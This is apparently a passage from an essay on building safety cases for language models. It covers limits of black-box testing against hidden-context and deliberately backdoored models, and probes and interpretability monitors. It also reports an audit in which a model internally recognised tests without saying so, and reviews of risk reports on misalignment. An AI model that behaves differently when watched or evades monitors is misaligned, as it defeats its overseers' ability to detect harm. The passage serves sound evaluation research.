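One reason is that the model has no fixed task. The signal reader has two outputs and can make one dangerous mistake, but a language model may translate a letter or change a company's database, and nobody can list every harmful thing it might do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover what such a model can do after training instead of specifying it beforehand. Developers also often lack an agreed right answer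 to score the model against, so they argue that it is no worse than an existing system. A company that builds on another company's model can't count on it staying frozen, because it may be updated without notice.

Large general-purpose models also have no agreed distribution of inputs. Engineers can estimate how often a train meets a red signal in fog, but users of a language model type whatever they like, and some try to make it misbehave. Developers can apply the 3/n rule to a set of test prompts, but the bound holds only for that mixture of prompts.

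Developers choose a type of model for its capability. A rule that allowed only models an assessor can read line by line would leave developers without a product. Lee and colleagues describe a safety-case template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Capability tests are central to the template because analysts cannot derive the model's behaviour from its design.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) concludes more generally that generative AI rests on statistical prediction, so any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. That goes slightly too far, because the collision-avoidance networks were also trained, and verifiers proved properties of them for every input in a region. Such a proof needs a property that someone can write down and a network that a verifier can handle, and language models usually meet neither condition.

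### Contexts that tests rarely reach

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what testing can miss when a model behaves differently in a rare context. The model contains a hidden yes-or-no variable, and its outputs are the same as a safe model's unless the variable is "yes", when it may do harm. The "yes" context makes up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in service. The model need not be deceptive, as in his example, one of several, of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

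Now take two models, a safe one and one with the hidden context. The chance that n random tests all miss the context is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If they do miss it, the two test records look the same, and an estimate that is close to one model's failure rate must be far from the other's. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ,

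where L is the difference in average harm between the two contexts, on a scale from 0 to 1. If nε is at most 1/6, this is at least 5δL/24, or about a fifth of the extra risk.

Suppose testers run 10,000 prompts and see no harm. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. But if the hidden context accounts for 1% of prompts in service, and the model always does harm there and never elsewhere, its true failure rate is 1%.

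| Share of test prompts in the hidden context | Chance that 10,000 tests miss it | Minimum expected error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.00001 |

In the first row, the failure rate in service is 33 times the 3/n bound. This is consistent with the rule, whose bound holds only for the test mixture. With these numbers, even the best possible estimate is off by almost 0.5 percentage points in the worse case, about twice the minimum error the theorem guarantees.

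When the two mixtures are the same, the theorem adds very little, because its lower bound is at most about 0.09/n, far below the 3/n bound. The theorem therefore quantifies the effect of unrepresentative tests, and developers of language models have no agreed way to make their tests representative.

Besides sampling at random, testers of language models look for weaknesses and follow up on suspicious answers. Srivastava's second theorem covers such testers, but it assumes that the harmful inputs are scattered at random, so no strategy can do better than chance. The context is then as rare in service as in testing, and the guaranteed error for the case in the first row falls to 0.0002 percentage points. But real contexts, such as snow, have features that a tester can think of.

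His third result concerns a deliberately sabotaged model that misbehaves only when one half of its input solves a mathematical puzzle in the other half. Someone with a secret key can produce such inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding one, provided that the tester cannot start with a solution and construct the matching puzzle.

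These are worst-case constructions, and Srivastava says they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. He leaves open whether restrictions on training or architecture could provably rule out such behaviour. A simple model class would at least expose it. For example, a decision tree can contain a rare and dangerous branch, but an assessor who reads every leaf will find it.

### What the white-box result assumes

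Srivastava also considers an evaluator who can look inside the model with a probe, a program that reads the network's internal activity and reports whether the hidden context is active. If the probe is right with probability α₀ when the context is absent and α₁ when it is present, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the failure rate in service to within t, with a chance η of being wrong, he says it is enough to have

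n ≥ 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²t²)

samples from service and the same number from testing. The frequency of the context in testing, ε, no longer appears.

The result assumes that the evaluator has samples from service, which the black-box testers lacked, and much of the improvement comes from those samples. With a probe that is right 90% of the time in both contexts, estimating the failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 154 million samples of each kind. If harm is visible in the service records, the evaluator can estimate the failure rate without a probe by averaging the recorded harm, and 1.8 million samples are enough by Hoeffding's inequality.

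The correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong as printed. Srivastava's proof weights the average harm among flagged inputs and among the rest by the size of each group, but his formulas omit these weights. Suppose the context makes up 10% of inputs in service and is always harmful, while everything else is harmless, so the true failure rate is 10%. With the same probe, average harm is 50% among flagged inputs and 1.2% among the rest. The formulas then give an overall failure rate of 1.2%, and more data would not correct the error.

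A probe could still be useful where harm is hard to see, for example when a model writes faulty code that nobody notices for months. Srivastava's estimate of how often the context occurs is correct, and an evaluator could assume the worst about what happens in it. But the evaluator has to know the probe's accuracy very precisely. If its false-alarm rate were 10.1% instead of 10%, the estimated frequency would be off by 0.125 percentage points, more than the tolerance in the example. And measuring how often the probe catches the hidden context requires examples of that context, which the tests failed to find. Researchers can train a model with a known hidden trigger and try the probe on that, but they have to assume that it works equally well on triggers nobody planted.

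### How far internal analysis has come

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural tests handle badly. A safety case most needs another kind of evidence for those failures. They also list false confidence, from partial or incorrect understanding, among the field's risks.

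Their survey includes methods that make the model itself easier to analyse, which is the closest this field comes to restricting the model class. In weight-sparse training, developers force most of a network's connections to zero, so that each unit depends on only a few others and researchers can trace what it does. But OpenAI researchers who trained language models this way in 2025 reported that the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability.

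Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have scaled back the aim of explaining a whole model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months.

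Translating internal activity into text has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model. One is trained to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to contain information about them. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, though in tests they became more informative as it continued.

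In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, but its written output contained no mention of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the audit findings with independent methods. The findings are directly relevant to Srivastava's setting because a model that can tell tests from real use has the information it would need to behave differently in the two, although they don't establish that Claude Opus 4.6 did so.

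According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. He expects the need for them to grow as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. For a safety case in the railway sense, an assessor would also need to know what share of harmful actions the monitors miss.

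### What a current safety argument rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed safety arguments for a language model so far. Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this second claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. A separate claim covers misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which is Srivastava's case. Anthropic rates the expected harm from it as low. One limitation it lists is that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than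 expected.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

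This is a bit like approving a signal reader because the train runs at walking pace. The argument can be sound, but it provides little evidence about the component and no longer holds once someone raises the speed. Developers of language models make the equivalent change several times a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the pilot for these reports, rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic's rating was "low".

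METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's previous report, in which the company argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. It rested partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do such research. Support of that kind is now weaker. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of July 2026, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability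 have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to show what they can't do.

The review process is also looser than on the railways, where the assessor knows which number the applicant has to reach. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the more basic problem is that companies don't make standardised claims an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system.

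### Building only what can be verified

Some researchers would rather change what companies build. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability. This is the model-oriented approach on a much larger scale, with a world model instead of a data model.

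The proposal allows for a large, opaque model, which could suggest an action together with a proof that the action is safe. A small program could then block every action whose proof fails. KI-LOK's monitor for train signs works on the same principle. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had gone further in 2023 and suggested extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which people could then verify. In an early experiment in 2024, Tegmark and colleagues tried to convert small networks into Python programs automatically and succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers.

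Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, not to the world itself. Proving that an AI-designed molecule will harm nobody would require an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of actual bodies. Engineers have good models of power grids and aircraft, but nobody has a good model of how people will react to an email. Supporters can reply that the world model only has to be cautious, like an overbound, and may allow for many possibilities at once. But a cautious enough model of human behaviour would probably block most emails.

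This is again the problem of p_out, the probability of a situation that the model leaves out. Nobody knows how to estimate p_out for a general-purpose assistant.

Since 2024, formal verification has advanced most for ordinary software. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making software verification feasible at a much larger scale. This makes the small blocking program more practical and helps wherever a model's output is code with a precise specification. If a language model writes a braking program and a proof checker confirms that it meets its specification, the safety case doesn't need to explain how the language model works. Proofs about the networks themselves remain far from this scale, since the best verifier often fails even on small vision transformers.

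### Frontier-AI law and model type

The main laws on the most capable models use the amount of computation in training to determine which models they cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶ and mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

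None of the three laws prohibits a type of model or requires one that people can interpret or verify. The EU's comes closest to addressing model type, by making developers document the architecture and the number of parameters. Under all three, a company that used that much computing to train a general-purpose model with provable safety properties would face the same basic duties as one that trained an opaque model.
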